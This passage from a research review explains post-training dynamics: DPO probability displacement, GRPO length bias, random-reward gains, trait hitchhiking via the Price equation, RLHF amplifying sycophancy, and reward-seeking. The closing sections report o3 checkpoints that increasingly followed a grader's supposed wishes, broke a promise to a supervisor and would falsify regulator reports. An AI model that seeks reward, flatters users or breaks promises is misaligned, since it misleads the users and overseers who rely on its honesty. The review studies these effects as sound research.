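*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also found the squeezing effect in models that take images as well as text, and traced it to rejected answers to which the model already gave low probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, with a score that flags harmful tokens before each update.

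### When displacement is harmless

In one of the experiments above, Llama-3-8B moved nearly all its probability on "Yes" to the same word with different spacing or capitalization, a change a user would hardly notice. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. They suspect that benign displacement is common in general instruction training, since DPO often improves models there.

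Fewer replacement answers are harmless in mathematics, because only a few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. But in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), DPO on general preference data raised Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics from 47.5 to 52.5, while lowering Mistral-7B's from 38.5 to 30.5.

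Pang and colleagues also tested whether preventing displacement makes a better assistant. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to those of a strong baseline, correcting for length. Plain DPO won 9.4% of comparisons. Removing the riskiest tenth of the pairs, ranked by CHES score, lowered this to 8.1%, and removing half lowered it to 6.2%. The drop to 8.1% is small enough to be noise, and the drop to 6.2% may partly come from having less data, but there was no sign of a benefit. Computing the scores took 50 minutes on eight processors, compared with 40 minutes to train on the whole dataset.

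Three altered losses designed to prevent displacement, including DPO-Positive, did worse still, at 4.3% to 4.6%. The model won 3.7% before DPO, so these losses lost most of DPO's gain. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that adding a fine-tuning term largely suppressed the fall in its own runs, but it did not test the same set-up without the term. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple tests.

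Similar pairs may be useful. *DCRM* (2025) rates pairs highest when the answers differ greatly in quality but little in other ways, which gives the model fewer irrelevant differences to learn. It measures similarity by edit distance and by the reference model's probabilities, so a pair could rate well and still have a low CHES score. For general training, a high CHES score seems a reason to inspect the data rather than delete it. The case for filtering is stronger when a dangerous answer could replace the preferred one, as when a harmful answer replaces a refusal.

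### Length bias

The gap h sums log-probabilities over every token in an answer, so a longer answer has more terms that can change h. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 400-token answer gains 4. If preferred answers tend to be longer, the model may learn to write longer answers instead of learning what made the preferred ones better. Yuan and colleagues mention that Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO in 2024 because of a length bias seen in practice. Other variants divide each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. These changes correct a known problem and are not evidence that anyone predicted it from the loss.

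An audit that uses the raw CHES score can introduce its own length bias. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have a positive dot product, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers and low-scoring pairs longer preferred ones. Removing high-scoring pairs would therefore tend to leave pairs in which the longer answer is preferred, so they corrected for length in the refusal experiment.

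The results of Pang and colleagues show how hard it is to separate length from quality. Their method uses DPO on pairs with clearly different ratings and supervised fine-tuning on the rest, and they say the fine-tuning counteracts overly long answers. The method raised the length-corrected win rate to 14.4%, but the uncorrected rate rose much more, from 16.8% to 36.7%, which suggests that the answers had become longer.

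## Did gradient analysis explain why reinforcement learning lengthened answers?

DPO adds up log-probabilities over every token, which can make a model's answers longer. GRPO divides by the number of tokens, but answers grew longer under it too. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, without supervised fine-tuning first. Its answers got steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to check and correct its own reasoning.

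Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that the GRPO formula was partly responsible.

### The GRPO objective

For each question, the model writes G answers and a checker gives each one a reward r. GRPO then maximizes the average over questions of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ),

where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

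Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current probability of the answer's t-th token divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a token whose probability has moved far enough is not pushed further in that direction. Some versions also subtract a KL penalty.

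Until clipping takes effect, each token of answer i has a weight proportional to Aᵢ/|oᵢ| in the gradient. The ordinary gradient of the average reward does not divide by the answer's length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this ordinary gradient as the average of an answer's reward times the sum of ∇log π over its tokens, so a token's weight does not shrink when the answer is longer.

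### What the two divisions do

When two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token of a 100-token answer with a weight of 0.01, but each token of a 1,000-token answer with a weight of only 0.001. If both answers are right and have an advantage of +1, training pushes up each token of the short answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one. GRPO therefore favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. Comparing scores would not reveal this, because a wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

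The other division, by the standard deviation, changes how much each question counts. If one of eight answers is right, the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8) ≈ 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples the advantages. If four are right, it is 0.5, and dividing doubles them. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong therefore gain influence relative to others. Ignoring signs, the eight advantages add up to 1.75 for the hard question and 4 for the evenly split one before the division, and to 5.3 and 8 after it. The hard question's influence thus rises from 44% to 66% of the evenly split question's.

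When all eight answers to a problem are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other got both right and wrong answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation weights all the answers to a question by the same factor, so it doesn't directly affect length. It could affect length indirectly if hard questions need longer answers. Liu and colleagues attributed the growth in answer length to the division by length.

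### What happened when researchers removed both divisions

Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the standard deviation and divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both methods, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Answers lengthened under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward began to level off, but under Dr. GRPO this later growth was much smaller. On five mathematics benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, at similar accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining gave similar results. These experiments support the claim that the divisions added to the growth, though answers also lengthened without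 them.

The comparison removed both divisions at once, so it can't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues also had two reasons to doubt that the growth came from newly learned self-checking. The base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha!" before any reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero was not necessarily more accurate when it reflected on its work.

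PPO's published objective doesn't divide by answer length, but all five open-source implementations they inspected did. An auditor who read only the objective would have missed this. Other researchers had seen answers lengthen under PPO, but their code contained the same bias, so their results didn't rule out the division as a cause of longer answers under GRPO.

DeepSeek researchers published the GRPO formula in 2024, so anyone could have worked out the effect of its divisions before R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues used that effect to explain the lengthening only after it was well known, and they supported their explanation with an experiment.

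### A weaker penalty is not a reward for length

A long wrong answer still loses probability under GRPO, but less per token than a short wrong one. Whether answers grow overall depends on the other answers in the group. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the total for right answers is equal in size to the total for wrong ones. If right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, the bias toward short right answers can cancel the bias toward long wrong ones.

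A toy example shows when they don't cancel. Suppose training can change only the chance of stopping after each token, and that this chance is now 1/650, for an average length of 650 tokens. An answer of n tokens with advantage A then changes the stopping chance in proportion to A·(1 − n/650). The model writes two right answers of 500 tokens each and two wrong ones, of 100 and 1,500 tokens.

| Answer | Advantage | Push toward stopping, undivided | Push divided by length |
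|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, 500 tokens each | +1 each | +0.46 in total | +0.0009 in total |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.85 | −0.0085 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | −1 | +1.31 | +0.0009 |
| Sum | 0 | +0.92 | −0.0067 |

Without the division, the long wrong answer has the larger effect, so the model learns to stop sooner. Adding the division gives the short wrong answer the larger effect, and the model learns to keep going even though the rewards are the same. But if both wrong answers had 800 tokens, the model would learn to stop sooner either way.

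So the division lengthens answers in this example only because the wrong answers to the same question vary widely in length and some are very short. A real model can also learn to shorten one kind of answer and lengthen another, so what it learns from short wrong answers must carry over to its other answers. The reward must also not favor short answers strongly enough to outweigh this effect. If longer answers are more often right, length will grow along with the reward whatever the formula divides by.

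### Do wrong answers vary enough in length?

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured this variation in two small models. The standard deviation of the lengths of answers to the same question was 1.10 times their mean in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 times their mean in a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's long answers. Under GRPO, the first model's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones, and training was unstable. Another method that also averages over each answer's tokens had the same trouble with that model. Both methods trained the second model stably. This result fits the toy example, but it comes from only two models, which also differ in other ways.

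Nohara and colleagues also report a failed attempt to shorten answers. They sampled 16 answers per question and trained on only the eight shortest, expecting the model to imitate them. Answers became longer than without the filter. The researchers suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers, so training no longer discouraged them. The result also fits the idea that penalties on long wrong answers limit length, and that dividing by length weakens those penalties.

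Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, looked at right and wrong answers separately. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer, while right answers lengthened only slightly. When they trained on right answers alone, neither kind lengthened much. They attribute the lengthening to the combination of giving every token in an answer the same credit and scaling that credit by the answer's length, both of which GRPO does.

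However, the experiment removed wrong answers from training but kept the division. It shows that learning from wrong answers made them longer, but the division may not be the cause. The mix of questions may also have affected length. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are the harder ones, and it may write more on those. The model trained only on right answers reached 53.6% accuracy, against 71.4% for GRPO, so its remaining mistakes probably included more of the easier questions.

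Mu and colleagues ran a closer test, though they were studying accuracy, not length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on either only right answers or only wrong ones, then cut its answers off at 8,192 tokens and measured how far its score fell. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the model trained on wrong answers lost 5.3 points and the one trained on right answers lost 3.8, which suggests that training on wrong answers made the model rely more on long answers. When they repeated the training without the length bias, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7. The gap narrowed only from 1.5 points to 1.2, so most of it seems to have had a cause other than the length bias.

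They used the same distilled model whose answers varied little in length in Nohara and colleagues' experiments. The toy example suggests the effect in that model would be small.

Samineni and colleagues regard the extra length as a side effect and found no evidence that it improved reasoning. But learning from wrong answers can be useful in itself. Mu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong answers averaged 64.7% on four benchmarks that differed from its training data, compared with 61.3% for one trained only on right answers.

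### The same division, but shorter answers

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that uses a single probability ratio for a whole answer, so clipping drops whole answers rather than single tokens. It keeps GRPO's division by answer length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, changing only the loss between runs. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

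They consider GRPO's own length bias fairly unimportant because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each step. GSPO upsets this balance because it clips far more tokens and, with the usual settings, clips more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors the short ones among them.

The correction multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. With this change, the average answer length on held-out questions rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for one text model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a larger one. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, from 11.8% to 14.7% and from 76.7% to 83.6%. Removing the division had shortened wrong answers under GRPO, but it lengthened answers under GSPO. Someone who spotted the division in the formula could not have predicted even the direction of its effect without knowing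 how clipping treats right and wrong answers.

Details outside the loss can also reverse the trend. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the training data, answers grew under GSPO instead of shrinking. In preliminary runs by Nohara and colleagues, answers got shorter when the program made many updates from each batch of samples, and longer when it made one update per batch. Those runs used a configuration based on DAPO, a GRPO variant that gives every token in a group equal weight, so they are further evidence that answers can lengthen without GRPO's division.

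### Were the longer answers better?

Answer length and skill are hard to separate because both often increase in the same training run. Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three models, using penalties of different strengths to vary answer length. Accuracy usually peaked at a medium length. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best penalized version scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000.

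The extra length may not have been wasted. The researchers also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. By this measure, models with longer answers kept improving even where their ordinary accuracy had leveled off or fallen. Their individual answers varied more, but the most common one was right more often. On the AIME 2025 problems, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, accuracy for two of the three models rose with length over the whole range tested. DeepSeek may therefore have been partly right to interpret longer answers as better reasoning.

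### Random rewards that raised scores

Researchers also used a detail of the GRPO formula to explain the stranger finding that random rewards improved a model's math score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

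When a coin flip decides the reward, every policy earns the same average reward, so an auditor who compared scores would have predicted no improvement. Analyzing the gradient leads to the same prediction. Because the reward is independent of the answer, each answer's average advantage is zero, and the unclipped updates average out to zero.

Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the missing part of the explanation. With ε = 0.2, training stops pushing up the probability of a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, but clipping still keeps it from being pushed much below 72%. Random pushes up and down therefore no longer cancel, and tokens that were already likely tend to gain. Training could then strengthen behaviors from pretraining without any information about which answers are right.

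The habit Shao and colleagues identified was reasoning by writing computer code without running it. Its frequency in Qwen2.5-Math rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from rewards that worked on Qwen models. The researchers' explanation is that not every model has a useful habit to amplify.

### Was clipping the cause?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same Qwen model on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. This is strong evidence that the gains don't require clipping.

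They also give a less convincing calculation. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs, and they estimate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, so a much smaller correction could still matter if it pointed in the same direction at every step.

The variety of the model's answers consistently fell over training with clipping and rose without it. Scores could improve in either case, so Chen and colleagues conclude that neither more nor less variety explains the gains. When they trained the Qwen model on harder competition problems, its score fluctuated and improved little.

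They suggest instead that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards. Without clipping, a distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training collapsed around step 150. A smaller Qwen-Math model did not make similar gains. To explain the difference, they calculate how much useful signal random rewards destroy. If c of G answers are right, the average loss is c(G − c)/G. For 16 answers, that is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are.

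This formula gives the same loss of 1.75 when only two answers are right, so the result isn't specific to strong models. The loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. The calculation can help explain why random rewards do less harm to a model that already gets most questions right, but not why its score would go up.

Samineni and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that GRPO performs about as well when it weights all right answers equally and all wrong answers equally. They infer that random rewards disturb only the advantages, which were not essential. But their method still uses a checker to tell right answers from wrong ones, and random rewards remove that information.

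### Memorized problems and the wrong prompt

Two other explanations do not involve the objective. According to Chen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen-Math models had probably already seen much of MATH-500, and suggested that random rewards bring out memorized solutions. Chen and colleagues reply that the smaller Qwen-Math model may also have seen the problems but improved little, while the Llama model did improve. But the Llama model's base and teacher models also showed signs of having seen MATH-500. The comparison therefore shows that having seen the problems is not enough to produce a gain, but not whether it is necessary.

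The format of the prompt may matter even more. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same benchmark without training it. It scored 50.6% with its standard prompt format and 69.0% with the question alone. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the group behind the random-reward result, reported that a meaningless prompt improved the same model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Both improvements are close to the 21.4 points gained from random rewards, so some of that gain may come from the model recovering from an unsuitable prompt.

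Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar concern about starting scores when they compared those reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attributed the gains partly to flaws in evaluation and found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

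When Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, they still gave clipping as the explanation but warned that such gains do not necessarily reflect improved ability. To test the competing explanations, researchers could train without clipping, test on problems written after the model's training data ended, and use the best available prompt before and after training.

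## Can a reward's effect on an unrewarded behavior be computed in advance?

Random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math reason in code more often, although they had nothing to do with code. Informative rewards also change behavior they don't score. If high-scoring answers happen to be more flattering than low-scoring ones, training with that reward will make the model more flattering. Animal breeders see the same effect. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

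Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They describe it with an equation George Price published in 1970 to explain how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

### The Price equation

Pick a trait and a way to score it, such as s(y) = 1 if the output y flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level, T, is the average of s over everything the model writes. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor

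ω(y) = π_new(y)/π_old(y).

Averaged over the old model's outputs, ω is exactly 1, because the new probabilities still add up to one. The trait's new level is the average of ω·s over the same outputs, so the change is

ΔT = E[ω·s] − E[s] = E[ω·s] − E[ω]·E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait gain more probability, on average, than outputs without it.

Suppose 20% of outputs flatter the user, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.3 and that of all other outputs by 0.925. Flattering outputs then make up 0.2 × 1.3 = 26% of the total, and the others 0.8 × 0.925 = 74%. The covariance between an output's multiplier and whether it flatters (1 if it does, 0 if not) is 0.26 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.06, which equals the six-point rise in flattery.

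A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. But some traits are internal, such as how strongly a certain pattern of activity appears inside the model as it processes a text. A training step can change that activity even for the same text. If Δs is the change in an output's score, the full equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

The derivation assumes only that the training step gives no probability to outputs that had none before. Under that assumption, the equation is true for any reward and any training method, so an experiment can test only how well its terms were estimated from a limited number of samples.

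### Models that learned to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, using GRPO-style updates on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer suggested by another person. Training rewarded the model for choosing the correct option, whether or not it was the suggested one. The suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no suggestions. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

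They then gave the models 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints, and compared how often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it with how often it chose the same answer when the hint suggested another. On this measure, 0 means the hint has no influence and 1 means the model always follows it. The influence ended near 0 in the control group and in the runs where hints were right 10% or 25% of the time. By the end, the model followed almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs at 50%, two of the three at 75%, and two of the three at 90%.

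The Price equation accounted for these changes well. Its estimate, summed over training and averaged over the three runs, differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 in every condition.

By comparing scores, an auditor could have determined beforehand that following hints can earn more reward than guessing but less than working out the answers. The questions had four options, so following hints beats guessing only when the hints are right more than 25% of the time. In the 75% condition, a model that follows every hint can earn only 75% of the available reward, while the control models learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly without hints. The auditor couldn't have predicted from these scores which runs would get stuck following hints, because runs with the same starting model, reward and hint accuracy ended differently.

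Hint-following also isn't much like the foxes' ears, because a model that follows a mostly correct hint gets more answers right by doing so. Soubki and colleagues built a cleaner case in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. An answer could also have a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was less common among them. It couldn't spread if no answer had it.

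### Accounting is easier than forecasting

To compute ω, an auditor needs the model from both before and after the training step. By then, the auditor can measure the trait directly in the new model. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes between checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) rather than forecasting a run.

A forecast would need a rule for how ω changes. In the flattery example, one step multiplied the odds of a flattering output by 1.3/0.925, or about 1.4. Ten such steps would bring flattery to 88% of outputs. But the factor might shrink as the model learns to write good answers that don't flatter, or grow as it finds more effective flattery, and the Price equation doesn't determine which.

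An auditor can get some information about direction from the starting model by sampling its outputs, scoring them for both the reward and the trait, and calculating the correlation. Soubki and colleagues did this for features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which they identified with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They tracked 15 features while training the model on school mathematics problems. Before training, five had the strongest positive correlation with the reward, five had the strongest negative correlation, and five had almost none. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so each text kept its score and Δs was zero.

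Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. The other five stayed near their starting levels overall, though some moved temporarily. The changes leveled off after about three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change fairly well, but not its size or duration. Ten of the 15 features also came from the extremes of the ranking, where the direction is easiest to predict.

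The Price estimates, which used both checkpoints at every step, had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. This correlation measures how well the estimates accounted for those changes, not the accuracy of a prediction made from the starting model.

### When the optimal policy supplies the missing factor

There is one case in which an auditor can calculate ω without training anything. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so for a jump straight from the reference model to the optimum, ω = exp(r/β)/Z. Putting this into the Price equation gives

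change in trait level = Cov(s, exp(r/β))/Z,

where the covariance is over the reference model's own answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved this formula directly from the optimal policy, without going through Price. They used it to study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula gets simpler. If p is the share of answers with the trait and β is large, the change is approximately

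p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)/β.

Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user's mistake, each agreeing answer scores 0.17 higher than each correcting one, and β = 0.5. The approximation gives a rise in the share of agreeing answers of 0.16 × 0.17/0.5, or 5.4 percentage points. The exact formula gives 6 percentage points, with the same factors of 1.3 and 0.925 as in the flattery example.

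Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect depends on how often the starting model already shows the trait. With the same reward difference, a trait found in 1% of answers would rise by only about 0.3 points. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident enough in its facts that it almost never agrees with a mistake, training has little agreement to amplify. Rich-get-richer dynamics are also one of the three main ideas in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, Geodesic's post about how the starting model affects reinforcement learning.

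Comparing average rewards can predict the wrong direction of change when β is small. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.15, so an auditor who measured only the averages would predict that agreement falls. At β = 1, the optimal policy does reduce agreement, from 20% to 15%. But at β = 0.5, it favors the charming answers so strongly that agreement rises to 42%.

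### Where the reward for agreement comes from

A reward model learns from human comparisons, so Shapira and colleagues also asked which comparisons produce a reward for agreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. This average is a different measure from how often people prefer the agreeing answer.

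Suppose agreement beats each of nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so good that it beats agreement 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09. The reward model therefore gives corrections the higher average score, because the rater's rare preference for a correction is much stronger than the frequent preference for agreement.

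One study measured how often real reward models favor agreement. It used factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added, or with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" after the model had answered. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts.

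They then used best-of-n sampling to see whether this difference predicted a change in behavior. Raising n made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less likely on the rest. They had measured the reward difference on another model's answers, so this result wasn't guaranteed. The test was still fairly easy, because the prediction came from the same reward model that picked the answers, and no training took place.

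They do report that a model was more sycophantic after PPO than before. The percentages alone don't imply this, because if the reward favors agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts, it favors correction on most, and the overall direction depends on the size of the shift on each prompt. The formula can also predict no change, as it would for the two reward models of Wang and colleagues, which gave sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses almost the same score.

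Researchers had documented the rise in sycophancy years before this analysis, so the theory explains a known failure. But Shapira and colleagues also make a prediction that they did not test. They expect training to produce more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompts and compares the answers, because people may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and a rater who wrote the prompt would then reward agreement more than an independent rater would. A data-collection team could check this at little expense.

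The formula also gives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. For each prompt, subtract

β·log(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing answer, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ its average over correcting ones. If the result is negative, no correction is necessary. In the example with the charming answers, the penalty at β = 0.5 is about 0.53 points, which keeps agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this policy is the closest one, as measured by KL, to the uncorrected optimum, but they did not train a model with it. Their correction needs a detector that can recognize agreement with a false belief, and training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

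### Will varied training produce models that seek reward?

Some researchers worry more about reward-seeking, a habit of working out what the grader wants and doing that, which no single answer can show. It differs from reward hacking. The bicycle that rode in circles hacked its reward without any idea that a reward existed. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model behaves as intended for the wrong reason. The model could cheat on a coding test but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it.

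A model that seeks reward and one that simply does the task can earn the same reward, so an auditor can't tell from their scores which one training will produce. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post from the safety organization Apollo Research, studies this question with a toy model of training. Each attempt at a task either involves thinking about the reward or doesn't. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and the approach that succeeds more often becomes more common.

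On a single kind of task, reward-seeking can outcompete the direct approach in two ways. It may succeed more often from the start and spread before the direct approach catches up, or it may start out no better but improve much faster. If neither holds, the model learns to do the task directly, and training gives it no incentive to reason about the grader.

Variety changes this because a habit learned on one kind of task can carry over to others. A simpler calculation than the post's gives the idea. Suppose reward-seeking starts with odds of 1 to 10,000, and each round of training on a task multiplies its odds there by 1.1, until the direct approach catches up after 50 rounds. The odds grow by a factor of 117, so reward-seeking reaches only 1.2% of attempts. Now add ten other kinds of task, and suppose that each round on each of them raises the odds by a further 1%. After 50 rounds the odds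 have grown by a factor of about 17,000, and reward-seeking makes up 63% of attempts. (Here the extra tasks also mean extra training, which accounts for part of the effect.)

In the post's model, enough variety can compensate for a very low starting probability, and the two form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot. The same pattern appeared in simulations where the tasks differed. But the result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage in skill on average and carrying over between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. The post calls several other assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker at all.

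A reader's comment under the post makes the good objection that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied training should favor every broadly useful habit, including the ones developers want, and the toy model cannot predict which of them a real model will pick up.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make qualitative arguments about training easier to compare and test. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research reports that the framework held up in tests across different training pipelines and models. Such tests can show that the measured pressures account for the changes in a trait. To show that task variety causes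 reward-seeking, researchers would also have to change that variety while keeping the computing budget fixed.

### Did o3 learn to please its grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the most direct evidence on whether reward-seeking grows. The researchers examined four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training.

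The researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, because a model simply told what a grader wanted might not believe it or might recognize a test. One copy learned, for example, that OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and another learned the reverse. If the copies' code differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader over leadership, and the size of the difference is the grader gap.

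The grader gap grew during training, on average across 14 coding evaluations and three such matters of style, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on two other tasks that the study examined closely.

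Later checkpoints might just be better at absorbing the documents. The small gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, since a model with no preference between users and EU law will show no gap however well it has learned what users want and what EU law requires. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none could account for the growth.

The study's most worrying result concerns honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the job.

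| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean the belief made it less honest. The 9% is striking because the model usually kept its word when it thought the grader cared, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

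Højmark and colleagues tested their method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified the right one. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this partly to the original model, which already leaned toward the grader. The method also responded to reward hacking. On one style choice, a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

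Researchers had argued for years that reinforcement learning would tend to produce reward-seekers, and the growth in o3 confirms the direction of that forecast. But the forecast gave no rate or threshold, and earlier work on the same training run had already found that the model reasoned about its graders more as training went on. The study also does not test the claim about variety, because all four checkpoints come from one run.

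In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji described an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable answers always makes a model seek reward, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, which concerns a different model and training run.

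Apollo Research's toy model is consistent with both outcomes. Reward-seeking might need more varied tasks than Olmo 3 trained on, or might have offered Olmo 3 no advantage in skill. But the toy model would have been equally consistent with the opposite pair of results. Using it to predict either outcome would have required measuring, before training began, the success rates of the two approaches, how fast each improves and how well each carries over to new tasks.

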